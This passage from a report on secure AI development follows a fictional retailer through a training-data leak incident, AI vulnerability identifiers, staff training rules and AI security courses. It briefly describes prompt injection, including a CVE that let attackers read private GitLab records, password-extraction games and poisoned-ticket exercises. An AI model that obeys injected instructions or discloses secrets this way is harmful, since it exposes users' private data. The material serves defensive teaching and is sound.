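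The team can add the correct rule to the system prompt within minutes, or use a filter written in ordinary code to block answers that mention the false one. Both help during the retraining, but the model may not follow the prompt, and a customer's unusual wording may get past the filter.

If the fault is in the base model, the retailer may not be able to repair it. The retailer can wait for the developer to fix it, switch to another model and repeat the fine-tuning, or contain the fault with other controls. ETSI requires developers to have contingency plans for cases where no update is possible. A company that trains its own large model can repair the fault itself, but another full training run may be far too expensive for one fault.

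### Identifiers for faults in models

A flaw in ordinary software usually gets a CVE identifier, a number in an international catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Users can look up the number to see which versions to replace. The system also works for some AI faults. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025) describes CVE-2024-3303, a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to read private records in GitLab, a platform for software developers. The record lists the affected versions and the releases that fixed the flaw.

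Faults in a model's weights rarely fit the CVE system, which assigns identifiers to publicly known security flaws. The chip company NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that most attacks exploit properties that all models share, such as memorising data, so nobody could tell what to fix from an identifier for one model. NVIDIA says the flaw is in the application that gives people unrestricted access to the model. It sees one possible exception, a backdoor that someone has deliberately trained into a particular set of weights. The CVE Board's AI working group, which was drafting advice on when AI faults should get identifiers, similarly told the board that most of these faults arise in applications (CVE Board, 2025).

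The argument holds for the GitLab flaw, which GitLab could fix in its own software. It is weaker when one version of a model leaks training data and the next does not. An identifier would help users of the older version, who otherwise depend on the developer to tell them about the leak. NVIDIA also publishes models, so it has an interest in who is held responsible.

Faults in hosted models are even harder to track. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations, which people can report through separate channels, and the company generally assigns no CVE identifiers to faults on its own servers. OpenAI can fix those faults for every customer at once, but a team that uses its models through an API may never learn that it was exposed before the fix.

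Related catalogues are also incomplete. CWE, a list of types of weakness, has a category called *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* (April 2026), which contains only four entries, including poor separation of input from a model's instructions. Its editors write that common attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them.

A flaw may have a published identifier but little accompanying analysis. On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry in its National Vulnerability Database and began to concentrate on the most dangerous ones, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026). Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. Participants in a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) said that AI tools were adding to the number of reports, and that more reports do not necessarily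 mean more risk. The retailer's operations engineer therefore has to judge each new flaw in a library by whether the team uses the affected part and whether outsiders can reach it.

### One fault from report to closure

The retailer predicted in its threat table that some personal details would remain in the tickets despite efforts to remove them. A customer finds one of the missed details eleven days after version 7 of the fine-tuned weights goes live.

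| When | What happens | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:10 | A customer asks about a broken lamp and reports that the answer contained a stranger's name and street | |
| 09:40 | The operations engineer finds the conversation in the log and thanks the customer | Treat it as a leak of personal data |
| 10:20 | The tester puts the question to an isolated copy 200 times, and the address appears six times | Give it the highest severity |
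| 10:30 | The product manager switches off the assistant | Use the web form without waiting for a diagnosis |
| 14:00 | A search of the logs finds four such answers, which reveal three people's details | Tell the three people, and report the breach within the 72 hours that UK law allows |
| 16:00 | Version 6 of the weights produces the same address | Do not roll back to version 6 |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | The original base model, which never saw the tickets, passes a short set of tests | Use it for general questions, without the refund tool |
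| Wednesday | The data engineer finds the cause | Correct the tickets and train again |
| Friday, 09:00 | Version 8 is ready | Repeat every test and hire an outside tester for a day |
| Next Wednesday, 10:00 | Version 8 meets the release criteria | Release it, with staff approving every refund for a week |
| Three weeks later | Monitoring has found no further leaks | Close the record |

Before the release of version 7, the tester had tried 300 times to extract personal details and failed, but none of those attempts mentioned a broken lamp. Even the exact question produced the address in only 3% of answers, so a tester who asked it ten times would have had a 74% chance of not seeing the address and might have dismissed the report.

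The team could have predicted that version 6 would not help, because its bill of materials lists version 3 of the tickets as the training data for both sets of weights.

The data engineer traces the leak to the program that removed personal details. It deleted addresses from the form's address fields but missed those that call-centre staff had typed into the body of a ticket. One customer's address appeared in 38 tickets, and models memorise repeated text more easily. The engineer corrects the program and saves its output as version 4 of the tickets.

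For version 8, the tester adds 3,000 questions worded like call-centre tickets, and a program compares each answer with the retailer's customer list. It finds no match, which puts the upper bound on the match rate for such questions at about 0.1%. The product manager accepts the remaining risk in writing.

Booth and colleagues advise teams to look for similar faults elsewhere before anyone reports them. The data engineer finds typed addresses in the chat logs, which the team planned to add to next year's tickets, and runs the corrected program on the logs too. The team keeps versions 6 and 7 in a locked archive as evidence until the regulator finishes the case, then deletes them along with version 3 of the tickets. It doesn't request a CVE identifier, because nobody outside the company uses the weights. The product manager adds a release criterion that the team must always have a tested fallback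 that was not trained on the tickets.

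## Deciding what each role must learn

Two of the fictional retailer's problems began with people outside the team. Call-centre staff typed addresses in places the data engineer's program did not check, and the web department let comments reach the search index. Neither group knew how its work affected the model. The guidance calls for training to fill such gaps in knowledge but leaves most of the content to the employer.

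### What the standards require

Booth and colleagues say that organisations first have to define roles (task PO.2.1), which should include model development, model operations and data science. They give high priority to task PO.2.2, which is to provide role-based training for everyone whose work contributes to secure development. Organisations should also review people's proficiency periodically and update the training. The guide's one AI-specific recommendation about the training is that it should cover vulnerabilities in AI models, threats to them and possible mitigations.

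ETSI makes training the first of its 13 principles. Four of the five provisions are requirements:

- Cyber security training must include AI security content, which the organisation regularly reviews and updates.
- The training must suit each person's role and responsibilities.
- All staff must keep up with the latest AI-related threats and, where available, the mitigations.
- Developers must receive training in secure coding and system design specific to AI.

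The fifth provision recommends spreading updates through several channels, such as bulletins and newsletters.

The principle applies to data custodians too, so at the retailer it extends to customer service. The fourth requirement is less clear about who counts as a developer. ETSI mentions vulnerabilities in algorithms and models, which suggests that the group includes machine-learning engineers as well as application developers. The retailer should also include the data engineer, who may write little of the assistant's code but chooses the model's training data.

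Neither document sets a number of hours, a syllabus or a pass mark. Read literally, ETSI's requirements could be met by showing each group a different 20-minute video. Booth and colleagues at least want employers to check whether people are proficient, though they do not define proficiency. Some vagueness is reasonable, because a company that trains its own models needs different lessons from one that calls a model through an API.

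The retailer can work out much of its syllabus from the rest of the ETSI standard. The product manager's spreadsheet already names an owner for each requirement, so the retailer can next work out what each owner has to be able to do. The machine-learning engineers, for instance, have to re-run evaluations on the base model, so they need to know how to do that and when a difference from the published score is suspicious. Provision 5.2.4-3 recommends keeping an audit log of changes to system prompts, so the application developers need to know how to keep one.

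### The AI Act's literacy duty

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk. From February 2025 it required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that wording. Since 27 July 2026, organisations have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but under the new text they need not guarantee any individual's level.

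The duty is still binding. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes it as an "obligation of means", a compromise between the Council's voluntary version and Parliament's more prescriptive one. Under the old wording, a regulator could ask whether employees knew enough, but the main question now is whether the employer took suitable measures, given what its staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it affects. The legislators explained that a strict duty would not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

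The duty also covers people who operate or use a system on the organisation's behalf, such as agency workers who review refund requests. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. The retailer therefore probably has this duty if its assistant answers customers in France.

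The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The definition does not mention attacks, so a course on false answers and privacy might satisfy Article 4 without teaching anyone how to find poisoned data.

Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) proposes three levels of training. Everyone would learn the basics, people who use AI in their jobs would learn the limits of their particular systems, and those who operate or oversee high-risk systems would have their competence assessed at least once a year. These levels are sensible for users but fit builders less well. The retailer's assistant is probably not high-risk, so its machine-learning engineers would need only the middle level, even though they can change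 how the assistant answers every customer.

### The NICE Framework and its counterparts

Employers can also start from a skills framework, such as the NICE Framework, a common vocabulary that NIST maintains for describing cybersecurity work in the US. Prebil (2024), in *Incorporating AI Tasks, Knowledge, and Skills in the NICE Framework*, distinguishes between work roles, which describe jobs, and competency areas, which describe what a learner can do in one subject. A competency area can apply to many jobs, so the one on AI security could be useful to both a systems tester and a privacy officer.

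The AI Security area (NF-COM-002) had only a title and a description until December 2025. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) then added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements, 38 of them newly drafted.

NIST also changed the description. The older version, in CISA's *Competency Areas*, covers securing AI against cyberattacks, containing it where it is used, and reducing the threat from malicious AI or malicious users. The new one covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, to get the benefits while limiting the risks. It suits a much wider range of employees, but the older one is closer to what the retailer's engineers do.

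NIST seems to have intended this breadth. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, the competency area would contain "a broad, basic set" of statements, and more specialised content on securing AI would go into work roles. The next release, *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), added a work role for managing supply-chain risk, with 35 new statements. These may help whoever checks the retailer's downloaded models. NIST listed no changes to AI Security in that release.

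The framework's statements are short phrases, such as "Skill in evaluating supplier trustworthiness" or "Knowledge of privacy laws and regulations". In version 2.1.0, NIST removed "Skill in implementing countermeasures" because it was too broad. Even the more specific statements name a skill without setting a standard for it. The retailer would have to turn "evaluating supplier trustworthiness" into a testable task, such as picking out the impostor among several model repositories.

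The AI Security list is more useful for finding gaps than for outlining a course. If the retailer spent ten minutes on each of the 90 statements, the training would take 15 hours per person, or 120 hours for the team, without including any practice. The product manager could instead mark which statements each job needs and which of those nobody on the team can yet meet.

The US Department of Defense has its own Cyber Workforce Framework, which NIST used as a source for the AI Security area. The defence framework defines whole jobs in AI, including an AI test and evaluation specialist and an AI risk and ethics specialist. It also includes military and intelligence work that NIST removed from the NICE Framework in March 2025. Separate job definitions help a very large employer recruit and assign staff, but in a team of eight, one person does several of these jobs.

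ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a skills framework in 2022 with 12 role profiles, such as penetration tester and risk manager. These are closer to NICE's work roles than to its competency areas. Interface draws on two newer frameworks for its training levels. DigComp 3.0, the EU's framework for digital skills, includes AI throughout its 21 competences. A benchmark from Skills England, a UK government body, covers technical, non-technical and responsible-use skills for AI at work. Both concern general AI skills, so either could help the retailer brief its wider staff, but the engineers need to know how to secure a model.

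### A syllabus for the retailer's team

The syllabus below is invented, like the team. The retailer has no security engineer, so the operations engineer and the tester share that role. The product manager acts as product owner, the person who decides what the assistant should do and whether to release it.

| Role | Decisions | Must be able to | Practice task | Proof of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
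| Data engineer | Which tickets to train on; who may change them | Trace a ticket to its source; find false rules and personal details | Search 2,000 invented tickets for 50 that break the returns policy and 20 hidden addresses | Finds at least 45 bad refunds and all 20 addresses in a new batch |
| Machine-learning engineer | Which outside models to accept; when to retrain | Check a signature, settings file and chat template; work out which weights came from bad data | Put three prepared models through the intake procedure | Correctly accepts or rejects six new models and explains each decision |
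| Application developer | What the model may read; which actions its tools allow | Treat the model's output as untrusted; check permissions and limits in ordinary code | Repair a refund tool that takes the customer's identity from the model's output | Repairs a different tool so that it blocks every forbidden request and still allows the legitimate ones |
| Security engineer (operations engineer and tester) | Which threats to test first; when to shut something off | Lead a threat-modelling session; adapt an attack; interpret a clean result; contain an incident | Attack an old version of the assistant that has a known weakness, then rehearse a rollback | The tester finds a new planted weakness and explains what the tests cannot rule out; the operations engineer restores a safe version within 30 minutes |
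| Product owner (product manager) | Which risks to accept; whether to release | Read a threat table and test report; notice missing owners and outdated assumptions | Make a release decision from an invented report with one failed criterion | Finds the problems in a second report and writes a decision that gives reasons, owners and deadlines |

The proofs use new material so that nobody can pass by remembering the answers to the practice task. They also include harmless cases so that an engineer can't pass by rejecting every model. Using six models makes it harder to pass by luck, since someone guessing at random has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right, compared with 1 in 2 for a single model.

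The syllabus calls for proof of skill because attendance is weak evidence of it. Interface notes that completion records show only that training happened, while an assessment can show whether understanding improved. Someone outside the team should set and mark the exercises. The retailer already plans to hire a security specialist for three days before the first release, and could pay the specialist for a fourth day to do this.

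If someone fails an exercise, the team should limit what that person may do alone. For example, until a machine-learning engineer can reliably spot an altered chat template, the other engineer should check every model the first wants to approve. The team should repeat an exercise when the work changes, such as when the assistant gets a second tool.

People outside the team need much less training. The web department must tell the team before a new kind of text appears on the help pages. Call-centre staff need to know which fields to use for addresses and why. Customer-service supervisors need to recognise a run of suspiciously similar complaints. A 15-minute briefing for each group, with an example from its own work, would probably cover this.

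### Who should learn what, and when

The guidance differs on whom to train. ETSI requires security training for developers, while NIST writes that the cybersecurity workforce must be prepared to secure AI. The reason to teach machine-learning staff about security is that they choose the data, models and settings every day, often before any security reviewer sees the work, so they can stop a bad file before it enters the pipeline. They may also need more help with ordinary security than with exotic attacks, since most of the flaws Wang and colleagues counted were traditional ones.

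The same finding supports teaching machine learning to security staff. Security engineers already understand access control, logging and incidents, and are used to thinking like attackers. They have a smaller set of subjects left to learn, such as poisoning, memorised data and the uncertainty in a model's test results. They are also more independent of the people who built the system. But a short course will not make them good at judging training data, and they may join a project too late to influence its design.

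A company with a security department should probably give some training to both its engineers and its security staff, so that each group can understand the other's diagrams and test reports. The retailer has no security department, so it should train its engineers and buy independent testing.

A small team could also send one person on a long course instead of training everyone. A specialist can follow new research, learn difficult techniques and answer colleagues' questions. With a fixed budget, ten days of training for one person may achieve more than a day or so for each of eight. But the team loses that knowledge if the specialist leaves, and colleagues may stop looking for problems they think are the specialist's responsibility.

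Training everyone protects decisions that no specialist sees. For example, an application developer might give the model an extra permission without thinking it worth asking about. ETSI's requirements also rule out training only a specialist, because all staff must stay aware of threats and developers need their own training. The retailer could teach everyone the basics and give the tester extra time to study attacks, with the operations engineer as the tester's substitute.

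A single course up front gives the team a shared vocabulary before it designs anything and a training record to show customers and auditors. It can also teach people about dangers they would not think to ask about. But some lessons will go unused for months. An engineer who learns to check a model in January may not download another until September. By then, the engineer may have forgotten the procedure, or it may have changed.

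Training engineers just before they need a skill avoids this delay. Before downloading a model, the engineer could spend 20 minutes on a prepared example and then follow the current checklist. This works only if the engineer realises the training is needed, and people in a hurry will skip the exercise. The retailer can build the reminder into its tools, so that a request to add a model to the registry opens the exercise. The team has to practise shutting down the assistant in advance, because an incident is a bad time to learn how.

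For the first year, the retailer could plan a half-day session for all eight people, using its own threat table, followed by a day and a half of practice for each role. That takes 16 person-days, compared with 24 if everyone attended a three-day course. Short exercises before a model download, a new tool or a release would add to the 16. The plan leaves little time for theory, so the two machine-learning engineers may also need an outside course.

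## Courses, exercises and certificates from industry

If the retailer's two machine-learning engineers look for an outside course, they will find many with both "AI" and "security" in the title. Some teach how to secure an AI system. Others teach programmers to use coding assistants safely, or security staff to use AI in their work. GIAC's *AI Security Automation Engineer (GASAE)* certificate, for example, is for people who build agents to do a security department's routine work.

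### What the courses teach

LFEL1012 is a free online course from OpenSSF that takes about an hour. *A New Course on Secure AI/ML-Driven Software Development* (Wheeler, 2025) lists its five parts: key concepts, the risks of coding assistants, using them safely, getting better code from them, and reviewing changes. The course does not cover training data or model weights. On OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, Wheeler cites a study in which AI tools wrote a function in an insecure way 45% of the time. Any of the retailer's engineers who use a coding assistant should therefore take the course.

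One of its ideas, the "lethal trifecta", also applies to building AI systems. It is the combination of untrusted content, private data and a way to send information out. The retailer's assistant has the first two, because it reads customers' messages and can look up their orders. It would have the third if the chat application did not remove outside links and images from its answers.

Longer courses come mainly from security training companies. The table compares SANS's *SEC545* and *SEC536*, as described in their syllabuses, with OffSec's *AI-300*. The entry requirements for AI-300 are from *OffSec AI-300 — Advanced AI Red Teaming*, a page by the training partner Ensign InfoSecurity.

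| Course | Intended learners | Time | Expected knowledge | Practical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC545 | Security engineers who protect AI applications | 5 days, or 30 hours of self-study | Linux, Git, containers and Amazon's cloud | 20 labs, including a final contest |
| SEC536 | Penetration testers, but also data scientists and machine-learning engineers | 3 days, or 18 hours of self-study | Web security and APIs; Python helps | 15 labs |
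| AI-300 | Experienced security professionals | 50 to 100 hours | Security basics and some familiarity with language models | Labs and a simulated attack on a company |

SEC545 is closest to the retailer's work. It covers fine-tuning, poisoned data sources, unsafe model files, and how to sign and scan models, but SANS rates it as advanced and expects hands-on security experience, which the machine-learning engineers may not have. SEC536 is easier to start and pairs each attack with the controls that would have stopped it.

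AI-300 starts at $1,749, and courses also take up working time. If both machine-learning engineers attended SEC545, they would spend ten working days on it between them, compared with 16 for the whole team's first-year training plan.

A course like NobleProg's for programmers who build with language models may suit application developers better. It requires no background in machine learning and does not cover training models. Cloud companies teach security for their own products. Microsoft's *Study guide for Exam SC-500* describes a security engineer who protects the identities, networks and data that AI workloads use, with tools such as Microsoft's key store. Trainocate's *Microsoft Certified Cloud and AI Security Engineer Associate* course for that exam takes four days. The course would suit the operations engineer if the retailer rented its servers from Microsoft.

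### What the certificates test

An examination can test recall (what a term means), judgement (what to do in a described situation) or performance (doing the job on a working system). The certificates below differ mainly in how much they test performance.

| Certificate | Examination | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| SecAI+ (CompTIA) | Up to 60 questions in 60 minutes, some of them practical | Recall and judgement |
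| AAISM (ISACA) | 90 questions in 2.5 hours | Managers' judgement |
| GAIPS (GIAC) | Multiple-choice questions and tasks on virtual machines; 2 hours in the trial version | Recall and performance |
| OSAI+ (OffSec) | 24-hour attack on a simulated company, then a written report | Performance, in attack only |

CompTIA's *SecAI+* exam has up to 60 questions in 60 minutes, so its practical tasks must be short. CompTIA (2025) lists 15 exam objectives. Eight give the candidate a scenario or a set of requirements, and the other seven require the candidate to explain, compare or summarize. Securing AI systems makes up 40% of the exam, and using AI for security work makes up 24%. The exam costs $359, according to ACI Learning's *CompTIA SecAI+*.

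AAISM is for people who already hold CISM or CISSP, two established security certificates, so it is of little use to a team with no security specialist. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAISM exam?* lists tasks such as setting policy and overseeing risk. The fee is $459 for ISACA members and $599 for others, according to Training Camp's *What Is AAISM*.

GIAC's *GAIPS Beta FAQs* says the GAIPS exam tests the objectives taught in SEC545. A related certificate for penetration testers, GAIPT, goes on general sale on 9 February 2027. GIAC says GAIPT holders can carry out prompt injection and exploit agents, but under all seven published objectives, candidates need only "understand" or "be familiar with" a subject. The practical questions may test more than that, but an employer could not tell from the objectives.

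OSAI+ is the most demanding of these exams. According to OffSec's exam guide, the network has eight scored machines, and candidates need 75 of 100 points to pass. The five machines with AI weaknesses are worth 15 points each, and the other three are worth 25 together. Candidates must therefore break into at least four of the AI machines, since three of them plus all the others would give only 70 points. Candidates may consult any reference, and OffSec encourages them to use AI throughout. They must document each attack so that a reader could repeat it, but they get no points for repairing anything.

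ISC2, which runs CISSP, is still developing an AI security certificate. ISC2's *Cybersecurity professionals are invited to help establish a global standard* (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the target for a pilot exam, while Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026) reported that testing should begin in early 2027. Axios also reported that ISC2 added AI questions to all nine of its existing exams in 2025. ISC2's guidance on those exams (ISC2, 2026) covers more than 50 subject areas. For CSSLP, its secure software certificate, ISC2 discusses data poisoning, prompt injection and model testing, but someone who passed before 2025 may not have been tested on any of these.

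ISC2 (2025) launched a Building AI Strategy Certificate, which people earn by completing six courses. The courses take about 16 hours and have no exam, according to Training Camp's *What ISC2's New AI Exam Guidance Means for Your CISSP Prep*.

All these providers profit from the belief that AI security skills are scarce. ISC2 announced its courses with a survey in which over a third of security professionals called AI their team's biggest skills shortfall. SANS tells prospective SEC536 students that they will join "a small group of practitioners". Learn Prompting advertises its certificate on its *AI Red Teaming* page by citing a median salary of nearly $178,000. None of these claims is evidence that a course makes anyone better at securing a system, though the shortage may be real. ACI Learning and Training Camp sell exam preparation, so buyers should confirm prices with the examining body.

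A certificate could help the retailer choose an outside tester, since OSAI+ at least shows that its holder has broken into AI systems under exam conditions. The retailer should still ask to see a sample report. The role-specific exercises it has already planned are a better test for its own staff, because they cover the work those people do.

### Which tasks the courses leave out

Prompt injection is easy to demonstrate, so courses might cover it at the expense of less dramatic subjects such as data provenance and recovery. The next table compares the published syllabuses with the main tasks of secure development. The entries for AI-300 come from OffSec's module list (OffSec, 2026).

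| Task | SEC545 | SEC536 | AI-300 | SecAI+ | AAISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Lab | Frameworks and case studies | Module, from the attacker's side | Scenario | Assessing threats |
| Tracing where data came from | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Explain why it matters | Keeping an inventory of data |
| Securing the pipeline | Labs | Attacks on exposed platforms | Module on attacks | Scenarios on access and data controls | Listed as a topic |
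| Checking outside models and software | Labs; signing and scanning | Mentioned, with no lab of its own | Module on attacks | One attack among many | Managing suppliers |
| Resisting prompt injection and protecting agents | Labs | Labs on attacks | Several modules on attacks | Scenario | Not named |
| Recovering from an incident | Lab on investigation | Not listed | Not listed | Scenario on evidence; rollback as a task to automate | Three management tasks |

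Industry training rarely covers data provenance or recovery, and where it does, it mostly teaches learners to explain or manage them. Prompt injection does not dominate, however. SEC545 has one lab named after it, alongside labs on unsafe model files, supply chains and deployment pipelines. Five of the 11 modules in AI-300 teach attacks on parts of a running application, such as its agents or search index. One module covers the supply chain, but it teaches learners to plant malicious files rather than keep them out.

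Other courses fill some of the gaps. Graduate School USA's *Securing AI/ML Systems* has a module on pipelines, which covers secrets and separate privileges for training and production, and another on monitoring and incident response. SANS's *Course SEC411 Brochure* also lists incident response for AI systems. A course by Ed Moyle covers AI bills of materials, according to Cal State East Bay's *Securing the AI/ML Development Lifecycle*. OpenSSF's free courses on Sigstore and on software bills of materials and provenance were written for ordinary software, but engineers can apply much of the material to model files.

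The gaps are more likely due to the work of preparing labs than to one subject pushing out another. In a prompt injection lab, the learner types a sentence and sees within seconds whether it worked. A provenance lab needs a dataset with a history to trace, and a recovery lab needs several versions of a working system. The longer courses also mostly train people to test or defend systems that others have built, and those people may never retrain a model. A syllabus is not enough to establish that one subject displaced another, and it does not list how many minutes an instructor spends on each.

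The retailer could send one of its two machine-learning engineers to SEC545 and have both take OpenSSF's free courses on signing and bills of materials. It would still have to teach recovery itself.

### How practical exercises work

Many labs use an application that an instructor has deliberately built with security flaws and runs on an isolated machine. Learners break into it and then work out which design choice let them in. In *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025), university students compromise a set of such applications built on language models. They later use models for security tasks with known answers, so they can see when a model's plausible answer is wrong. Known answers also make an exercise much easier to mark.

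In a capture-the-flag contest, the organiser hides a short piece of text, called the flag, where a learner can reach it only by exploiting a flaw. Submitting the flag proves that the attack worked, so a computer can do the marking. Most of these contests reward only breaking in, but the one at the end of SEC545 is more useful to developers because students also have to fix the flaws they find.

Prompt-injection games are simpler. A model has a password and instructions not to reveal it, and the player tries to make the model disclose it. Each level adds a defence, such as a filter on the answers. A game like this takes ten minutes and needs no technical knowledge, so the retailer's product manager and the web department could play. The mistake is giving the model the password at all, but players may conclude that the solution is a better filter. Whoever runs the game should therefore end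 by asking what information the model needed.

In a guided threat-modelling session, a facilitator brings a diagram and asks what could go wrong at each trust boundary. The retailer should use its own diagram, so that the group improves the retailer's threat table while learning the method. Nobody has a complete list of correct answers for a real system, so the facilitator can score the group only on threats that are already known, such as customers' comments reaching the search index.

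Incident rehearsals come in two forms. In a tabletop rehearsal, the facilitator reads out events and participants say what they would do. This takes few resources and shows whether they know whom to call. In a live rehearsal, participants restore the system, which can reveal problems that wouldn't come up in discussion.

### A recovery exercise for the retailer

This invented exercise combines a live rehearsal with a search through data. The outside specialist prepares it, because anyone on the team who did so would know the answer. The materials are:

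- 2,000 invented tickets in two exports, the second of which contains 30 planted tickets from five accounts. They show staff refunding opened headphones after 90 days, although the policy allows only 30.
- Three versions of a small model. Version A learned from the first export, and B and C from the second.
- An isolated copy of the assistant running version C, with an imitation payment system.
- Training logs with the hash of each dataset, and a bill of materials in which the training data for version B is marked "unknown".
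- The returns policy and 40 test questions, none of which mentions headphones.

| Time | Task | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Read a complaint from a customer who was promised a refund on 60-day-old headphones | Product manager |
| 0:10 | Switch off the refund tool and check that the web form works | Operations engineer and application developers |
| 0:25 | Ask the customer's question 50 times and count the false promises | Tester |
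| 0:45 | Find the tickets behind the false rule and the accounts that sent them | Data engineer |
| 1:20 | Work out which versions learned from those tickets | Machine-learning engineers |
| 1:40 | Restore a safe version, check its signature and run the 40 questions | Operations engineer and tester |
| 2:00 | Decide whether to reopen the assistant, and record the remaining risk | Product manager |
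| 2:10 | Compare the team's work with the specialist's answers; finish at 2:30 | Specialist |

Version A is the only safe choice. The obvious mistake is to go back just one version, to B, which passes all 40 questions because none of them tests the false rule. To rule out B, the engineers have to find the dataset's hash in the training log and match it to the second export.

The specialist marks the exercise out of 20:

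- 3 points for switching off the refund tool within 15 minutes and checking the web form
- 2 for reporting both the number of false promises and the number of attempts
- 6 for the planted tickets, one for every five found, minus one for every five harmless tickets wrongly removed
- 5 for choosing version A and explaining the choice from the records
- 2 for checking the signature and running the test questions
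- 2 for a written decision that names an owner and the remaining risk.

The team needs 15 points to pass, but fails if it restores version B, whatever its total. The session takes 20 hours of staff time, plus perhaps a day for the specialist to prepare. A second run needs a different fault, such as an altered chat template.

### Teaching inside a company

An exercise once or twice a year will not cover every decision, so companies also build teaching into everyday work, for example by appointing security champions. These are engineers who stay in their own teams but spend part of their time on security. They answer colleagues' questions and ask the security department for help with problems that are too difficult. The retailer has no such department, so its champion, probably the tester, would need a few hours of the outside specialist's time each month. Without that help, the champion might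 not know enough to handle the added responsibility.

Design reviews teach people while they work on something they care about. Microsoft, for example, has published questions for reviewing machine-learning systems. A developer who has to explain how the team would notice poisoned data learns that the team needs a way to detect it. The retailer could turn those questions into a one-page template covering new data, new tools and how to return to an earlier version. Templates save time, but people soon learn to copy the previous answers, so a colleague should pick one answer in each review and ask for evidence.

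Automatic checks work even when engineers forget their training. In its CSSLP guidance, ISC2 expects professionals to set explicit limits on a model's error rate and automatically stop a release if the model exceeds them. The retailer's registry could similarly reject any weights that lack a signature or a recorded dataset.

Wheeler argues in the OpenSSF podcast against choosing between education and tools, because people can always override a tool and need education to use it well. At the retailer, an engineer who doesn't understand why the registry rejected a file may look for a way around the check, particularly on the day before a release. The error message should therefore give the reason, name someone who can help and link to the short exercise on checking a model.

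## Government and university programmes

Governments also pay for training in AI security, partly to fill their own jobs. In the United States, many public programmes combine AI and cybersecurity. They teach both how to use AI to defend computer systems and how to defend AI systems from attack, but only the second prepares someone to build an AI system securely. General AI awareness training, which teaches office staff to use a chatbot sensibly, is separate from both.

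### Catalogues and short courses

CISA runs the National Initiative for Cybersecurity Careers and Studies (NICCS), a website that lists courses from outside providers. It has thousands of online and in-person courses for people at every level, according to CISA's *Cyber Training Updates*. Providers match their courses to the NICE Framework before listing them. NICCS checks that providers are legitimate and recognised for good material, but it does not endorse any course.

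One entry in the NICCS catalogue, *Developing Secure Software*, is a free online course from OpenSSF that requires only basic knowledge of software development. It would suit the application developers at the fictional retailer, though it teaches ordinary secure programming. The catalogue is useful for finding such a course but not for judging its quality, and the number of courses listed does not show how many cover AI or how many people finish them.

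CISA also teaches federal staff directly. Its Federal Cyber Defense Skilling Academy offers full-time, instructor-led virtual courses, and CISA closes applications for a session on incident response once it has 30 participants. Federal employees and military staff can also use a practice lab on secure programming, in which they examine code that lets an attacker run database or operating-system commands (CISA). AI teams also need these skills, which belong to the traditional part of their work.

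Federal staff can get an introduction to AI security from outside providers. Graduate School USA's *AI Security Fundamentals for the Cyber Workforce Course* covers the risks of agents, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and basic defences such as filtering and human review. It lasts one day, which is long enough to learn what the defences are but leaves little time to practise them.

### Scholarships in return for government work

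Since 2001, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has paid for students to study cybersecurity in return for a period of government work. By October 2025 the programme had enrolled 6,146 students, of whom 5,341 had graduated, according to NSF's *2025 SFS Biennial Report* (2026). The NSA has hired 846 of them, more than any other employer, and the navy, air force and army have together hired over 900.

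In February 2026 NSF renamed the programme from CyberCorps to CyberAICorps and extended it to AI, in line with a 2025 executive order that gave AI priority in such scholarships. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service* sets out two focus areas. Students in the AI area learn to protect AI systems and must take at least four AI courses and two cybersecurity courses. Students in the cyber area learn to use AI in security work and must take at least four cybersecurity courses and two AI courses.

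A college has to choose one area for its application. NSF's *FAQ* says a college in the cyber area may count AI material spread across its security courses as the equivalent of a separate AI course. This makes it easier for a security department to qualify, but students who study AI only as part of security courses may never train a model.

Scholars receive a stipend of $27,000 or $37,000, and the grant also covers tuition, fees and professional development. They must be US citizens or permanent residents, complete summer internships and then work for a government organisation for at least as long as they held the scholarship. Anyone who does not start a qualifying job within 18 months of graduating must repay the money, unless they get an extension or waiver.

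NSF announced the first awards under the new name on 28 July 2026, and MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards* lists the 14 institutions that received them. Michigan Technological University will use its $1.9 million to fund 11 two-year scholarships, or about $173,000 per scholar, according to Fournier's (2026) *Michigan Technological University receives $1.9 million NSF award*. The University of West Florida will support 16 scholars with $1.74 million, or about $109,000 each, according to Business News This Week's *UWF Center for Cybersecurity and AI Receives Dollar 1.74M NSF Award*. The grants also pay for other things, such as mentoring, so the per-scholar figures are not the price of a degree.

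### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The scholarships depend on the government having jobs to offer. From February 2025, agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services withdrew job offers to scholars, according to emails described by Defense One (2025). NSF stopped enrolling new scholars that autumn and resumed in January 2026. In April, CISA cancelled summer internships that students had already secured. A shutdown had left it able to pay only its employees' salaries, GovExec (2026) reported.

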